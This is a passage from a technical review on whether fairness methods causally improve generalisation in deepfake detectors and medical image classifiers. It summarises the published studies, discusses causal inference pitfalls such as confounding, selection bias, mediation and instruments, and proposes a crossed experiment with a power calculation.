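where β is the effect of fairness itself. We can't work out β by comparing methods, because each one brings its own unknown "other effects". If those effects were zero, the DFD results for CADDM would imply that lowering Skew by 0.1 raises AUC by 0.4 points when the change comes from reweighting, and by 5.0 points when it comes from adding normalisation. Formal mediation analysis tries to separate such routes, but *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* explains that it too requires every way of setting the intermediate variable to have the same effect on the outcome.

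In a third graph, some training methods reduce reliance on demographic cues, which improves both fairness and generalisation. This would explain Ding and colleagues' results with channel removal, but it can't be the full explanation, because a detector can become fair while its features still reveal demographic group. Ezeakunne and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess which of six groups a person belonged to from several detectors' features. It was right 22.1% of the time using PG-FDD's features and about 40% of the time using those of their own detector, compared with 17.0% for always guessing the most common group. Yet their detector was fairer, with a maximum equalised-odds gap of 1.5 points compared with 9.6 for PG-FDD.

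The evidence therefore favours a causal graph in which the training method affects generalisation by routes other than the group gap. Fairness may still have its own effect, but these experiments don't show one. Someone choosing a fairness method should check how each method performs on unfamiliar data, because a smaller gap doesn't reliably predict a higher AUC.

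## Results from medical imaging and other image classifiers

Outside deepfake detection, fairness methods sometimes raise a classifier's accuracy on new data and sometimes lower it. Studies of "fairness under distribution shift" can test either whether a fairer classifier is more accurate on new data, as Cheng and colleagues claim, or whether a classifier that is fair on its original dataset stays fair on new data. Most of the medical evidence concerns the second question, so there is less evidence on the first than the number of studies suggests. A classifier could keep the gap between patient groups small at a new hospital and still misdiagnose more patients from every group there.

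### From one hospital to another

The largest medical study is mainly about whether fairness carries over to new datasets. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR) and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They trained one network for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four sensitive attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race), six training methods, 12 settings per method and three random seeds. All the networks had the same architecture, so differences in capacity can't explain the results.

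The group gap is based on the errors most likely to harm patients. For recognising a healthy X-ray, it is the difference between patient groups in how often a network calls a sick patient healthy. For the other three tasks, it is the difference in how often a network misses the disease.

On held-out X-rays from Boston, the gap between the oldest and youngest patients reached 30 points. Networks whose internal features encoded more about a patient's group also had larger gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five cases that Yang and colleagues highlight. This fits the shortcut argument, although a network can encode a patient's group without using it. Several fairness methods closed the gaps with little loss of AUC. They included GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, and DANN, which uses adversarial training to remove group information from the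 features.

That fairness often didn't carry over. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, Yang and colleagues correlated the networks' gaps in Boston with their gaps elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 for gaps by age in detecting fluid around the lungs, but −0.50 for gaps by sex and race in detecting a collapsed lung. It was negative for five combinations and weakly positive for another three.

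AUC carried over much better. In all 16 cases, networks with a high AUC in Boston tended to have a high AUC elsewhere. This is indirect evidence against a large effect of fairness on generalisation. If fairer networks did much better on new data than expected from their Boston AUC, that AUC would probably have been a worse predictor. But Yang and colleagues did not directly compare fairness with AUC on new data, so there could still be a small effect in either direction.

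They also tried to choose a network that would be fair on new datasets, using only the Boston data. They considered only networks with an AUC close to that of the best ordinary network, and compared ways of choosing among them across 42 combinations of new dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the network whose features contained the least information about a patient's group worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the six training methods, DANN had the smallest average gap on new data.

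The p-values for these comparisons are as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, far too small for a test on 42 cases. Yang and colleagues apparently treated 1,000 bootstrap averages as independent observations. The ranking of the methods may still be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the p-values suggest.

Fairness also had drawbacks on the original data. In the healthy X-ray task, networks with smaller error gaps had larger differences between groups in calibration, meaning how well predicted risks match actual rates of disease. The correlations ranged from −0.45 to −0.85.

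A simple identity shows why a gap can reappear:

gap on new data = gap on old data + (change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate).

For example, one network trained on X-rays from Stanford misclassified sick women and sick men as healthy at rates only 0.1 points apart. On the Boston X-rays, that error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, so the gap grew to 3.2 points. Closing the gap at Stanford does not equalise those two increases.

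### Compound shifts

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, explain such failures with a causal graph. They add a variable S for the place the data come from. S can affect three things:

- **Sensitive attributes (S → A).** Patients at the new site may be older, for example.
- **Labels (S → Y).** A disease may be more common at the new site among patients of the same age and sex, or doctors may diagnose it differently.
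- **Images (S → X).** A different camera may change how the same disease looks in the same kind of patient.

A compound shift includes more than one of these arrows, and the arrows present determine which kinds of fairness carry over. The equalised-odds gap stays the same if patients in the same group with the same label produce the same distribution of inputs at both sites, so a change in the mix of ages alone doesn't affect it. The demographic parity gap stays the same if the distribution of inputs within each group does, so it can change when a disease becomes more common. Neither gap is guaranteed to stay the same under a new forgery method, because that changes the images themselves.

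Schrouff and colleagues trained a skin-condition classifier on 12,024 cases from the United States and tested it on 1,843 from Colombia. They counted a case as correct if the right condition was among the classifier's top three guesses. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 points on the American cases and 12.86 points on the Colombian ones.

Statistical tests found all three arrows. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Three of the 27 categories of skin condition differed in frequency even after adjusting for age and sex. The images also differed after adjusting for age, sex and condition. Such tests can miss differences in small samples, so a negative result doesn't prove that an arrow is absent.

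They tried a fairness method only on a task that used patient records instead of images. The network predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. They trained it on patients from general units, then adjusted its predictions to equalise error rates across age groups. In those units, the adjustment cut the accuracy gap between age groups from 7% to 0.8%. In specialist heart units, it widened the accuracy gap from about 7% to 11.4% and the equalised-odds gap from 5 to 16 points.

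The adjustment may have backfired because the original network's relative performance on some groups reversed between the general units and the heart units. It performed relatively badly on patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units but relatively well on them in the heart units, so a correction that helped them in the general units would have added to their advantage in the heart units. This is good evidence that fairness can fail to transfer, but it doesn't show whether the adjustment made the network more or less accurate overall on the new patients.

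### Three sources of dataset bias

Whether a fairness method should help also depends on why the training data are biased. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, divide the information in an image into features caused by the disease, X_Z, and features that reveal the patient's group, X_A. A dataset is unbiased if the group features add nothing to the prediction once the disease features are known:

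P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z).

They describe three ways in which a dataset can break this rule:

- **Prevalence disparity.** The disease is more common in one group. For example, unequal access to skin clinics can distort how common a disease appears to be among patients of different races.
- **Presentation disparity.** The same disease looks different in different groups. For example, doctors in one region may refer patients for ultrasound scans at a later stage of the disease.
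- **Annotation disparity.** Similar patients get different labels. For example, software that extracts diagnoses from written reports may work better in English than in Spanish.

The right response depends on whether the difference will persist where the classifier is used. The higher rate of Alzheimer's disease in older people will persist, for example, but a difference caused by unequal access to clinics might disappear at a hospital that everyone can use. The training data can look identical in the two situations, so this judgement requires medical knowledge. The table gives the predicted effect of fairness methods in each case.

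| Source of bias | If the difference persists | If the difference disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Removing group information lowers accuracy | Rebalancing the data or removing group information should help |
| Presentation | Removing group information lowers accuracy | Unclear whether any current method helps |
| Annotation | Removing group information lowers accuracy | Methods help only under strong assumptions, and consistent relabelling may be necessary |

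Deepfake datasets could have the first two kinds of bias, since the share of fakes could differ between groups and forgery traces could vary with skin tone. Annotation disparities should be rarer, because the people who make a dataset usually know which images they faked.

### When removing sensitive information helps

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, studied methods that remove group information from a network's features. They asked when such a method can be both effective and harmless. "Effective" means that it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept. "Harmless" means that it keeps everything useful for predicting the label in the test data. The argument, which also underlies the proof by Jones and Glocker, has three steps:

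1. An ideal network with unlimited data keeps group information only if it helps predict the training labels. Removal can therefore be effective only if the training data are biased.
2. Removal discards the group features, so it can be harmless only if they are useless in the test data, which means that the test data are unbiased.
3. If both datasets have the same distribution, they can't be biased and unbiased at once. Removal therefore can't be both effective and harmless.

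A distribution shift makes a benefit possible but doesn't guarantee one. The claim that a benefit requires a shift holds only under ideal training. With little data, an ordinary network may use group information that has no real value, and removing that information could help even without a shift.

To find out what happens under a shift, they deliberately created each kind of bias. They used five datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, with 11 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. In one group's training data, they took half of the images showing disease and blurred them (presentation bias), deleted them (prevalence) or labelled them as healthy (annotation). They trained 660 networks, using ordinary training and two adversarial removal methods, and tested them on unaltered images.

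This experiment measured accuracy on new data in the sense that the bias was gone, but the hospitals and cameras stayed the same. Removal improved accuracy only under presentation disparities, and only when a patient's group was easy to recognise from the image. These gains were under five points and went to the disadvantaged group. Under the other two kinds of bias, removal gave little benefit, and it did serious damage when group was hard to recognise.

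These results are nearly the reverse of the 2023 predictions, in which prevalence disparities were the most promising case for removal. One possible reason is that deleting half of a group's sick patients, unlike blurring, gives the groups different shares of disease. Forcing their features to match would then remove evidence of disease, much as FairReL lost evidence of forgery when it didn't separate images by label. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the second removal method compares patients with the same label and showed the same pattern.

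The benefit of removal depended most on how easily the group could be recognised, which Jones and Glocker measured by training classifiers to predict the group. Their AUC ranged from 64.2% for sex in retinal photographs to 98.6% for sex in one set of chest X-rays. Across the 11 combinations, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between this AUC and the benefit of removal was 0.56 for the disadvantaged group and 0.60 for the other group. A value of 0.60 means that in 44 of the 55 pairs of combinations, removal did better where the group was easier to recognise. When a group is hard to recognise, its features may be more entangled with those of the disease, so removing them damages the disease features too.

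There is also less need to modify ordinary training in those cases. When Jones and Glocker mislabelled 25% of one group's sick patients as healthy, accuracy did not fall significantly in any combination where the AUC for predicting group was below 90%. The networks couldn't easily tell the groups apart, so they learned one rule for everyone, mostly from correct labels. Where group was easy to recognise, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy.

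Adversarial removal lowered AUC in the deepfake detection tests by Lu and colleagues, even though gender and skin tone are usually visible in a face. So a recognisable group doesn't guarantee that removal will help.

The medical experiment may also underestimate the benefit of removing group information, because Jones and colleagues treated the unaltered datasets as unbiased. Yang and colleagues found significant differences between demographic groups in the X-ray datasets they trained on, both in how common disease was and in the images themselves. If some of those differences help predict disease, removing group information would lower accuracy on the unaltered test images.

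### Corrupted images

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *FairSAM*, measured both fairness and accuracy on new data by training networks on clean images and testing them on images with added noise or artificial snow. Their method builds on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours network weights that tolerate small changes and is the kind of optimiser used in PG-FDD. FairSAM also gives each demographic group equal total weight and, within each group, more weight to difficult images.

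The next table shows accuracy on corrupted images, then the accuracy gap between two groups, in percentage points. The first two tasks use CelebA photos, the third uses FairFace (a face dataset with balanced groups), and the last uses chest X-rays.

| Training method | Big nose, by age | Blond hair, by sex | Sex, by age | Fluid around the lungs, by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.0%, 21.5 | 88.3%, 15.3 | 59.6%, 6.0 | 71.8%, 14.5 |
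| Fairness penalty | 62.2%, 4.1 | 88.2%, 14.7 | – | – |
| Reweighting | 76.6%, 17.7 | 88.4%, 14.1 | – | – |
| GroupDRO | 76.5%, 12.7 | 90.8%, 0.8 | 51.3%, 8.1 | 76.1%, 8.4 |
| SAM | 79.8%, 21.2 | 91.1%, 8.4 | 68.9%, 8.4 | 78.6%, 5.4 |
| FairSAM | 78.9%, 11.9 | 92.9%, 4.0 | 68.9%, 11.7 | 80.3%, 0.3 |

The same fairness method can have opposite effects on different tasks. GroupDRO narrowed the gap between groups and raised accuracy when classifying blond hair and chest X-rays. When classifying big noses, it narrowed the gap but lowered accuracy, and on FairFace it widened the gap and lowered accuracy. The fairness penalty levelled down on the big-nose task, cutting accuracy from 84.6% to 63.2% in the better-served group and from 63.1% to 59.0% in the other.

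SAM uses no demographic labels, yet it narrowed the gap between groups and raised accuracy in both blond-hair and chest X-ray classification. This fits the rival causal graph, in which the training method improves both fairness and accuracy. On FairFace, FairSAM was 9.3 points more accurate than ordinary training, even though its gap between groups was almost twice as large.

Dai and colleagues still count the FairFace result as a success because they judge fairness mainly by how evenly corruption lowers accuracy across groups. FairSAM's accuracy fell by 14.7 points in one group and 15.4 in the other when the images were corrupted, a difference of 0.7 points. But the groups already differed by 12.4 points on clean images, and most of that gap remained.

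Dai and colleagues ran each experiment three times and report standard deviations usually below 0.1 points, so training noise can't explain most of these differences. However, the overall accuracy of 68.9% for SAM on FairFace may be a mistake, since SAM's accuracy in the two groups implies about 65.9%.

The benefit also depended on the network. In another FairFace test, one group's images had stronger noise added. With ResNet-18, a small standard network, FairSAM was 10.4 points more accurate than ordinary training, but the gap grew from 0.2 to 5.4 points. With the pretrained foundation model DINOv3, accuracy rose by only 0.9 points and the gap shrank from 18.8 to 17.5 points.

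### New visual styles

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Face4FairShifts*, tested a more drastic change. Their dataset has 100,000 faces in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained classifiers on three styles, tested them on the fourth, and averaged the results over all four choices of test style. One task was to recognise elderly people, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

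In a comparison of six methods designed to be both fair and accurate on new data, accuracy ranged from 74.6% to 82.3%, and the demographic parity gap ranged from 12.5 to about 15 points. Methods with smaller gaps were usually more accurate (rank correlation −0.94). The correlation was −0.67 with the equalised-odds gap, and −0.60 when race was the sensitive attribute.

Cheng and colleagues would predict this pattern, but it comes from only six methods, and their designers, like those of DAID and FairReL, were trying to improve both measures.

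The comparison also does not include an ordinary classifier. In a separate experiment on the same dataset, Lin and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained classifier was 88.0% accurate at recognising elderly people in an unseen style, higher than any of the six fairness methods. But the two experiments may have used different settings, and accuracy is a poor measure when few faces are elderly. The ordinary classifier's F1 score, which is low when a classifier finds few true cases or raises many false alarms, was only 25.7%. GroupDRO was 88.2% accurate but had an F1 score of 3.8%, so it must have recognised very few elderly people.

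### Results by study

The table below separates the two questions. In entries with an arrow, the first figure is for the original classifier and the second for the fairness method. Gaps are in percentage points and apply to new data unless otherwise noted.

| Study | Shift | Fairness method | Change in group gap | Change in accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Chest X-rays from other hospitals | Adversarial removal (DANN) | Smaller on average | No direct comparison |
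| Schrouff and colleagues | General to heart intensive care, using patient records | Adjusted predictions | 7 → 0.8 on original data, about 7 → 11.4 on new data | No overall figure |
| Jones and colleagues (2025) | Blurring in one group's training images disappears, group easy to recognise | Adversarial removal | Probably smaller | Up by less than 5 points in the disadvantaged group, little change in the other |
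| Jones and colleagues (2025) | Missing or mislabelled patients in training, but not at test | Adversarial removal | No direct comparison | Little benefit, with large losses where group is hard to recognise |
| Dai and colleagues | Clean to snowy photos, big nose | Fairness penalty | 21.5 → 4.1 | 79.0% → 62.2% |
| Dai and colleagues | Clean to noisy photos, blond hair | GroupDRO | 15.3 → 0.8 | 88.3% → 90.8% |
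| Dai and colleagues | Clean to noisy photos, sex | GroupDRO | 6.0 → 8.1 | 59.6% → 51.3% |
| Dai and colleagues | Clean to corrupted chest X-rays | GroupDRO | 14.5 → 8.4 | 71.8% → 76.1% |
| Lin and colleagues (*Face4FairShifts*) | Unseen visual style | Six methods | 12.5 to about 15 across methods, with no ordinary classifier | 74.6% to 82.3% across methods |

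## What would justify calling the link causal

Adjusting for other variables turns a correlation into a causal estimate only under conditions that the data can't fully confirm. Cheng and colleagues met some of these conditions by training their own detectors, so their experiment is fairly good evidence that reweighting can improve generalisation. Showing that fairness caused the improvement requires more assumptions.

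### Conditions for a causal reading

Back-door adjustment gives the effect of fairness on generalisation if:

- **There are no unmeasured confounders.** Among detectors that match on the adjusted variables, fairness must be unrelated to anything else that affects generalisation. Statisticians call this exchangeability.
- **Fair and unfair detectors exist at every level of the confounders.** The technical name for this is positivity.
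- **The treatment is well defined.** "Making a detector fairer" fails here, because different ways of doing it have different effects on AUC.

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, point out that nobody can test exchangeability with observational data alone. They warn that calendar time can be a confounder. Newer language models need less computing power to reach a given benchmark score, perhaps because their architectures are better or because their training data increasingly resemble the benchmark.

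Calendar time may matter for deepfake detectors too. Cheng and colleagues' comparison includes 11 detectors without a fairness method. We can split these by year of publication and recalculate the rank correlation between Skew and AUC within each group. A negative value means fairer detectors generalise better.

| Detectors | Celeb-DF | DFD | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | −0.41 | −0.35 | +0.36 |
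| The 4 from 2019–2020 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.40 |
| The 7 from 2022–2025 | −0.46 | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| The same 7 plus the two fairness methods | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.37 |

On DFDC, the newer detectors are less fair on average (Skew of 2.37 against 2.09) but have a higher AUC (63.2% against 60.8%). This makes the overall correlation between Skew and AUC positive even though it is negative within each period, which is another case of Simpson's paradox. The reversal fits the idea that a confounder hides a benefit of fairness, although the confounder here, the detector's period, isn't in Cheng and colleagues' graph. But each period has very few detectors, and the pattern disappears when we add the two fairness methods, both from 2024.

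The year of publication stands in for whatever changed in how people train detectors. Likely candidates are:

- **Pretraining data.** Starting from CLIP instead of Xception raised AUC on every test dataset and changed the group gaps, as Lu and colleagues found.
- **Training images and their augmentation.** Augmentation means altering training images, for example by blurring them. The choice of fakes matters as well. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) studies a bias against people who aren't speaking. Detectors trained only on one face-swapping method, FaceSwap, had a much smaller bias than those trained only on another, Deepfakes. They also generalised worse, with an average AUC of 83.0% across four forgery methods, compared with 93.3%. The bias isn't demographic, but the training data affected both the bias and generalisation, as a confounder would.
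- **The stopping rule.** *Paired Geometric Supervision for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) compares four rules for choosing which saved version of a network to test. Two of its test datasets were both truly unseen under only one of the rules, because the others used related data to make the choice.
- **Tuning effort.** Suppose ten equally good settings give AUCs that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. A team that reports the best of the ten on the test data will gain about 1.5 points on average from luck alone.

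Adjusting for all four confounders would not be feasible with published detectors. It would take at least 32 detectors, and Cheng and colleagues compared 13. Even if each confounder had only two levels, there would be 16 combinations, and positivity would require at least one fair and one unfair detector in each.

Their own experiment avoids most of this by design, but the stopping rule could still be a confounder. They trained each detector "until convergence", and a reweighted loss may take longer to converge than an ordinary one, so the 2.35-point gain might come partly from longer training.

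### Selection bias in published comparisons

Adding two fairness methods removed the negative correlations in the table above. Selective publication could produce the same pattern. Suppose researchers train 100 detectors and fairness really does go with accuracy on new data:

| | Accurate on new data | Inaccurate on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 40 | 10 |
| Unfair | 10 | 40 |

Among all 100 detectors, 80% of the fair ones are accurate and only 20% of the unfair ones are. If detectors are published only when they are fair, accurate or both, the 40 that are neither go unpublished. Of the published detectors, 80% of the fair ones are accurate, but so are 100% of the unfair ones, because an unfair detector must be accurate to be published. A reader would therefore see a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, even though the two have a strong positive association across all 100 detectors.

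Including ordinary baselines in papers reduces this bias. If ten of the 40 failures appear as baselines, 50% of the published unfair detectors are accurate. The association is then positive again, though weaker than the real one.

The choice of which detectors to compare can also create a positive link between fairness and accuracy. Suppose the two are unrelated across 100 detectors, with 25 in each combination of fair or unfair and accurate or inaccurate. If a paper compares only baselines that are neither fair nor accurate with new methods chosen for being both, every fair detector in the comparison will be accurate and every unfair one inaccurate. Papers that propose a method for improving both properties, as Cheng and colleagues' does, are at risk of this bias.

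Training a set of detectors chosen in advance and reporting all of them solves both problems. Adjusting for capacity or training data does not, because the missing detectors are absent for reasons related to the outcome.

### The effect of a method and the effect of fairness

"Reweighting improves generalisation" and "reweighting improves generalisation by making the detector fairer" need different evidence.

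The claim about reweighting needs only an experiment that assigns the training method at random or uses every method in every setting, not an explanation of how reweighting works. König and colleagues define the effect of a change to training, for a given training recipe, as the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) likewise averages over random seeds and holds everything else fixed.

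The claim about fairness is about mediation. Let T be the training method (1 for reweighting, 0 for ordinary training), M the group gap and Y the AUC. M(t) is the gap that a detector would have under method t, and Y(t, m) is its AUC under method t if the gap were m. Then:

total effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

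The direct effect is how much reweighting would change AUC if the gap stayed as it was under ordinary training. The indirect effect, the one that matters for Cheng and colleagues' hypothesis, is how much AUC changes because reweighting changes the gap. The two add up to the total effect.

Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)), the AUC a reweighted detector would have if its gap were the one it would have had without reweighting, so estimating it requires extra assumptions. Assigning T at random rules out common causes of the method and the gap, and of the method and AUC, but not common causes of the gap and AUC. We would have to measure and adjust for all of those, and the training method must not affect any of them.

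That last assumption is almost certainly false here. Reweighting changes which features a network learns, and those features affect both its gap and its AUC. Measuring the features wouldn't solve the problem, because they are a result of the reweighting. We therefore couldn't trust the estimate from a standard mediation analysis of Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

### Reweighting as an instrument

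An instrument lets us estimate a causal effect even when some confounders are unmeasured. It is a variable that changes the supposed cause, shares no causes with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. Dividing the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on the supposed cause gives the effect of the supposed cause on the outcome.

Randomly assigned reweighting would meet the first two requirements if it reliably narrowed the gap. The requirement that it affect AUC only through the gap is the weak point. Suppose each point by which the gap narrows raises AUC by b points, and reweighting narrows the gap by a points and also raises AUC directly by c points. The instrument then gives

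(c + ab) / a = b + c/a.

If reweighting narrows the gap by 5 points and raises AUC by 2.35, the estimate is 0.47 points of AUC per point of gap. That is right only if c is zero:

| Direct effect of reweighting (c) | True effect per point of gap (b) | Instrument's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.47 | +0.47 |
| 2.35 | 0 | +0.47 |
| 4 | −0.33 | +0.47 |

The same data are consistent with fairness improving generalisation, harming it or having no effect. The error c/a also grows as the method's effect on the gap shrinks.

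If the effect of fairness is constant, different methods used as instruments should give similar estimates of it, provided they are valid. Comparing their estimates is therefore a partial check on validity. Lu and colleagues' results on DFDC fail this check. With adversarial removal, AUC fell by 0.39 points for each point by which the summed FPR gap shrank, but with full-feature alignment it rose by 0.32 points. Unless the effect of fairness varies, at least one of these methods must affect AUC other than through fairness.

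### Earlier causal studies of trained models

Researchers who study why neural networks generalise have faced the same problem with other network properties. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) examined about 40 "complexity measures", such as the size of a network's weights, that are supposed to predict the difference between training and test error. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so this isn't out-of-distribution generalisation. The paper noted that a training setting could change both a measure and that difference in error, even if the measure had no effect on it.

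They dealt with this by training 2,187 networks, one for every combination of three values of seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate. They calculated rank correlations only among networks that differed in a single setting, then averaged the results. A measure that tracked depth but was otherwise random would have an overall correlation of 0.36, but only 0.11 by this stricter method. Among the measures they tested, one from a well-known theoretical bound had a correlation of −0.43, the opposite of the predicted direction. The best measures, which reached 0.52, were of "sharpness", meaning how easily small changes to the weights damage performance.

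Jiang and colleagues also considered penalising a measure during training, as many fairness methods do, to see whether generalisation improved. They decided against it, partly because a penalty can make a network harder to train, so they would have learned little about the measure if generalisation had not improved.

They then tested whether each measure still carried information about generalisation once they knew up to two of the settings. This test assumed that settings affect generalisation only through some measure. For fairness, that would mean assuming that settings affect generalisation only through fairness, the same assumption that makes reweighting a doubtful instrument.

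Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging results because a good average can hide complete failures. They tested 24 generalisation measures on pairs of settings that differed in one respect, with ten seeds per setting. Each measure predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one pair. They also discarded pairs whose difference was within the noise between seeds, which left 328 of the 4,000 pairs that differed only in width.

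By this standard, fairness should improve generalisation in each setting, not just on average. Cheng and colleagues' single average can't show that it does.

Dziugaite and colleagues also explain how a property can predict generalisation without causing it. A support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier, learns small weights when it can separate two classes by a wide margin, so small weights predict low error. But doubling all the weights after training leaves every decision unchanged. A group gap may also predict generalisation without causing it, since changing the decision thresholds can change the gap without changing AUC.

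Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) applied causal methods to fairness in *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*. They used 12 fairness methods on three datasets of personal records, applying each to varying shares of the data. An algorithm then inferred six causal graphs, one for each of two sensitive attributes in each dataset. The graphs linked 46 variables, such as accuracy and several fairness measures. They had 138 arrows on average, but only 14 appeared in all six.

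The trade-offs were just as unstable. On census records, with sex as the sensitive attribute, eight of the 12 methods showed a trade-off between accuracy and the difference between groups in the rate of favourable predictions, but only one showed a trade-off between accuracy and the ratio of those rates. Six doctoral students checked samples of the graphs and disagreed with 2% to 10% of the arrows, but they were reviewing the algorithm's graphs, not drawing their own. The test data also came from the same source as the training data, so the study doesn't address generalisation to data from other sources.

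Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, looked for cases where a fairness method stops working. They inferred a causal graph from a dataset, a process that usually leaves the direction of some arrows undecided. They then generated artificial datasets from different versions of the graph and searched for two similar datasets on which a fairness method had opposite effects. Of two methods that adjust a classifier's decisions after training, one was robust in 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and classifier, and the other in 2 of 15.

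A search for failures will find more of them than a random sample would, and Monjezi and colleagues assume that there are no unobserved confounders. Still, both studies suggest that the average effect of fairness on one dataset poorly predicts the effect on another, though neither used images.

### A more decisive experiment

A better test would borrow Jiang and colleagues' crossed design and apply it to deepfake detectors. It would vary three things:

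- **Training mix:** the original FF++ mix, a balanced one and a more skewed one, all with the same number of images and people and the same share of each forgery method.
- **Size:** three widths of a single architecture, all with the same pretraining.
- **Training method:** ordinary training, reweighting, feature alignment, and a sham version of each of the two fairness methods.

The sham reweighting would use the same weights but shuffle the group labels first, so that the heavy weights fell on random people. Like real reweighting, it would make training depend heavily on a few images, but it would not systematically help rare groups. The researchers should shuffle the labels by person rather than by frame, because real reweighting gives similar weight to every frame of the same person. They should also shuffle real and fake images separately, to preserve the balance between them.

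The sham alignment would make features similar across random groups, showing how much of the benefit comes from training the network to represent fakes of different people alike. In a balanced training set, reweighting and its sham should both match ordinary training, so comparing the three is a check for mistakes.

Every detector would get the same number of training steps and amount of tuning, and the researchers would use only FF++ to decide when to stop training. They would measure AUC within each group, because it doesn't change when all of a group's scores shift by the same amount. They would also test separately on new people with familiar kinds of forgery and on new kinds of forgery with a familiar population.

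| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Neither real nor sham reweighting beats ordinary training | Reweighting doesn't help here, and the earlier gain was noise or specific to its setting |
| Real and sham reweighting help equally | Uneven weights help, whichever groups receive them |
| Real methods beat their shams, but equally fair detectors have different AUCs | Using demographic groups helps, but not only by narrowing the gap |
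| Real methods beat their shams, and each point of gap closed brings the same gain for every method, mix and size | Fairness itself probably helps |

Even the last result wouldn't prove that the link is causal. Both methods might reduce reliance on demographic cues, and that reduction might separately narrow the gap and raise the AUC in fixed proportion. Testing more methods that work in different ways would make such a coincidence less likely.

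### How many training runs it would take

The number of runs depends on how much AUC varies when only the seed changes. For a comparison of two training methods, the usual formula is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²,

where n is the number of runs per method, σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With σ = 2 points and δ = 2.35 points, n is 11.4, so each method needs about 12 runs.

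Measured values of σ differ widely:

| Source | Seeds | Test data | Variation in AUC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Stillness Looks Fake* | 5 | FF++ | Differences of at most 0.12 from one reference run |
| *Energy-Based Constraint Networks* (2026) | 5 | FF++ | Standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.5 |
| *Energy-Based Constraint Networks* | 5 | Celeb-DF | Standard deviation of 1.9 |
| Lu and colleagues | 3 | FF++ and three unfamiliar datasets | Standard deviation of at most 0.4 |
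| *Unleashing Vision-Language Semantics for Deepfake Video Detection* | 3 | Celeb-DF, DFD and DFDC | Standard deviation of about 0.4 to 0.6 |
| *Paired Geometric Supervision for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* | 3 | Average over unfamiliar datasets | 0.3 |

Two points is therefore a cautious assumption, but one detector varied almost that much on Celeb-DF. Its results on FF++ were much more stable, so a detector can be stable on familiar data and still vary on unfamiliar data. If Cheng and colleagues' detectors varied as much and they trained each only once, the 95% interval for their 2.35-point estimate would run from about −1.4 to 6.1 points.

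Three to five seeds also give only a rough estimate of σ. If the variation is normally distributed, a standard deviation of 0.6 points from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.3 to 3.8, and one of 1.9 points from five runs with a true value from 1.1 to 5.5. The experiment should start with about ten runs of ordinary training to measure σ properly.

The required number changes quickly with σ and with the size of the effect:

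| Standard deviation between runs (points) | Runs per method to detect 2.35 points | Runs per method to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 |
| 1.9 | 11 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 12 | 63 |

The formula slightly underestimates how many runs are needed when samples are small, so two runs would be too few in practice. The one-point column matters because reweighting alone raised CADDM's AUC by only 1.0 to 1.3 points.

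Using the same seeds for both methods could reduce the number of runs needed, and *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* recommends reporting such paired differences. If paired runs had a correlation of 0.5, six pairs would estimate the difference between methods as precisely as 12 unpaired runs per method. The correlation may be much lower, though, because a different loss soon changes the course of training.

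The crossed design has 45 combinations (three mixes, three sizes and five training methods). Each method appears in nine of them, so two runs per combination, or 90 in total, give 18 runs per method. That is enough to detect an average effect of 2.35 points even if σ is 2. Testing whether the effect differs by 2.35 points between two sizes takes about 23 runs per method at each size, which means eight runs per combination and 360 in total.

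A well-equipped laboratory could do this. Cheng and colleagues took 233 minutes to train EfficientNet on one high-end GPU. At that rate, 90 runs would take about 350 GPU-hours and 360 runs about 1,400.
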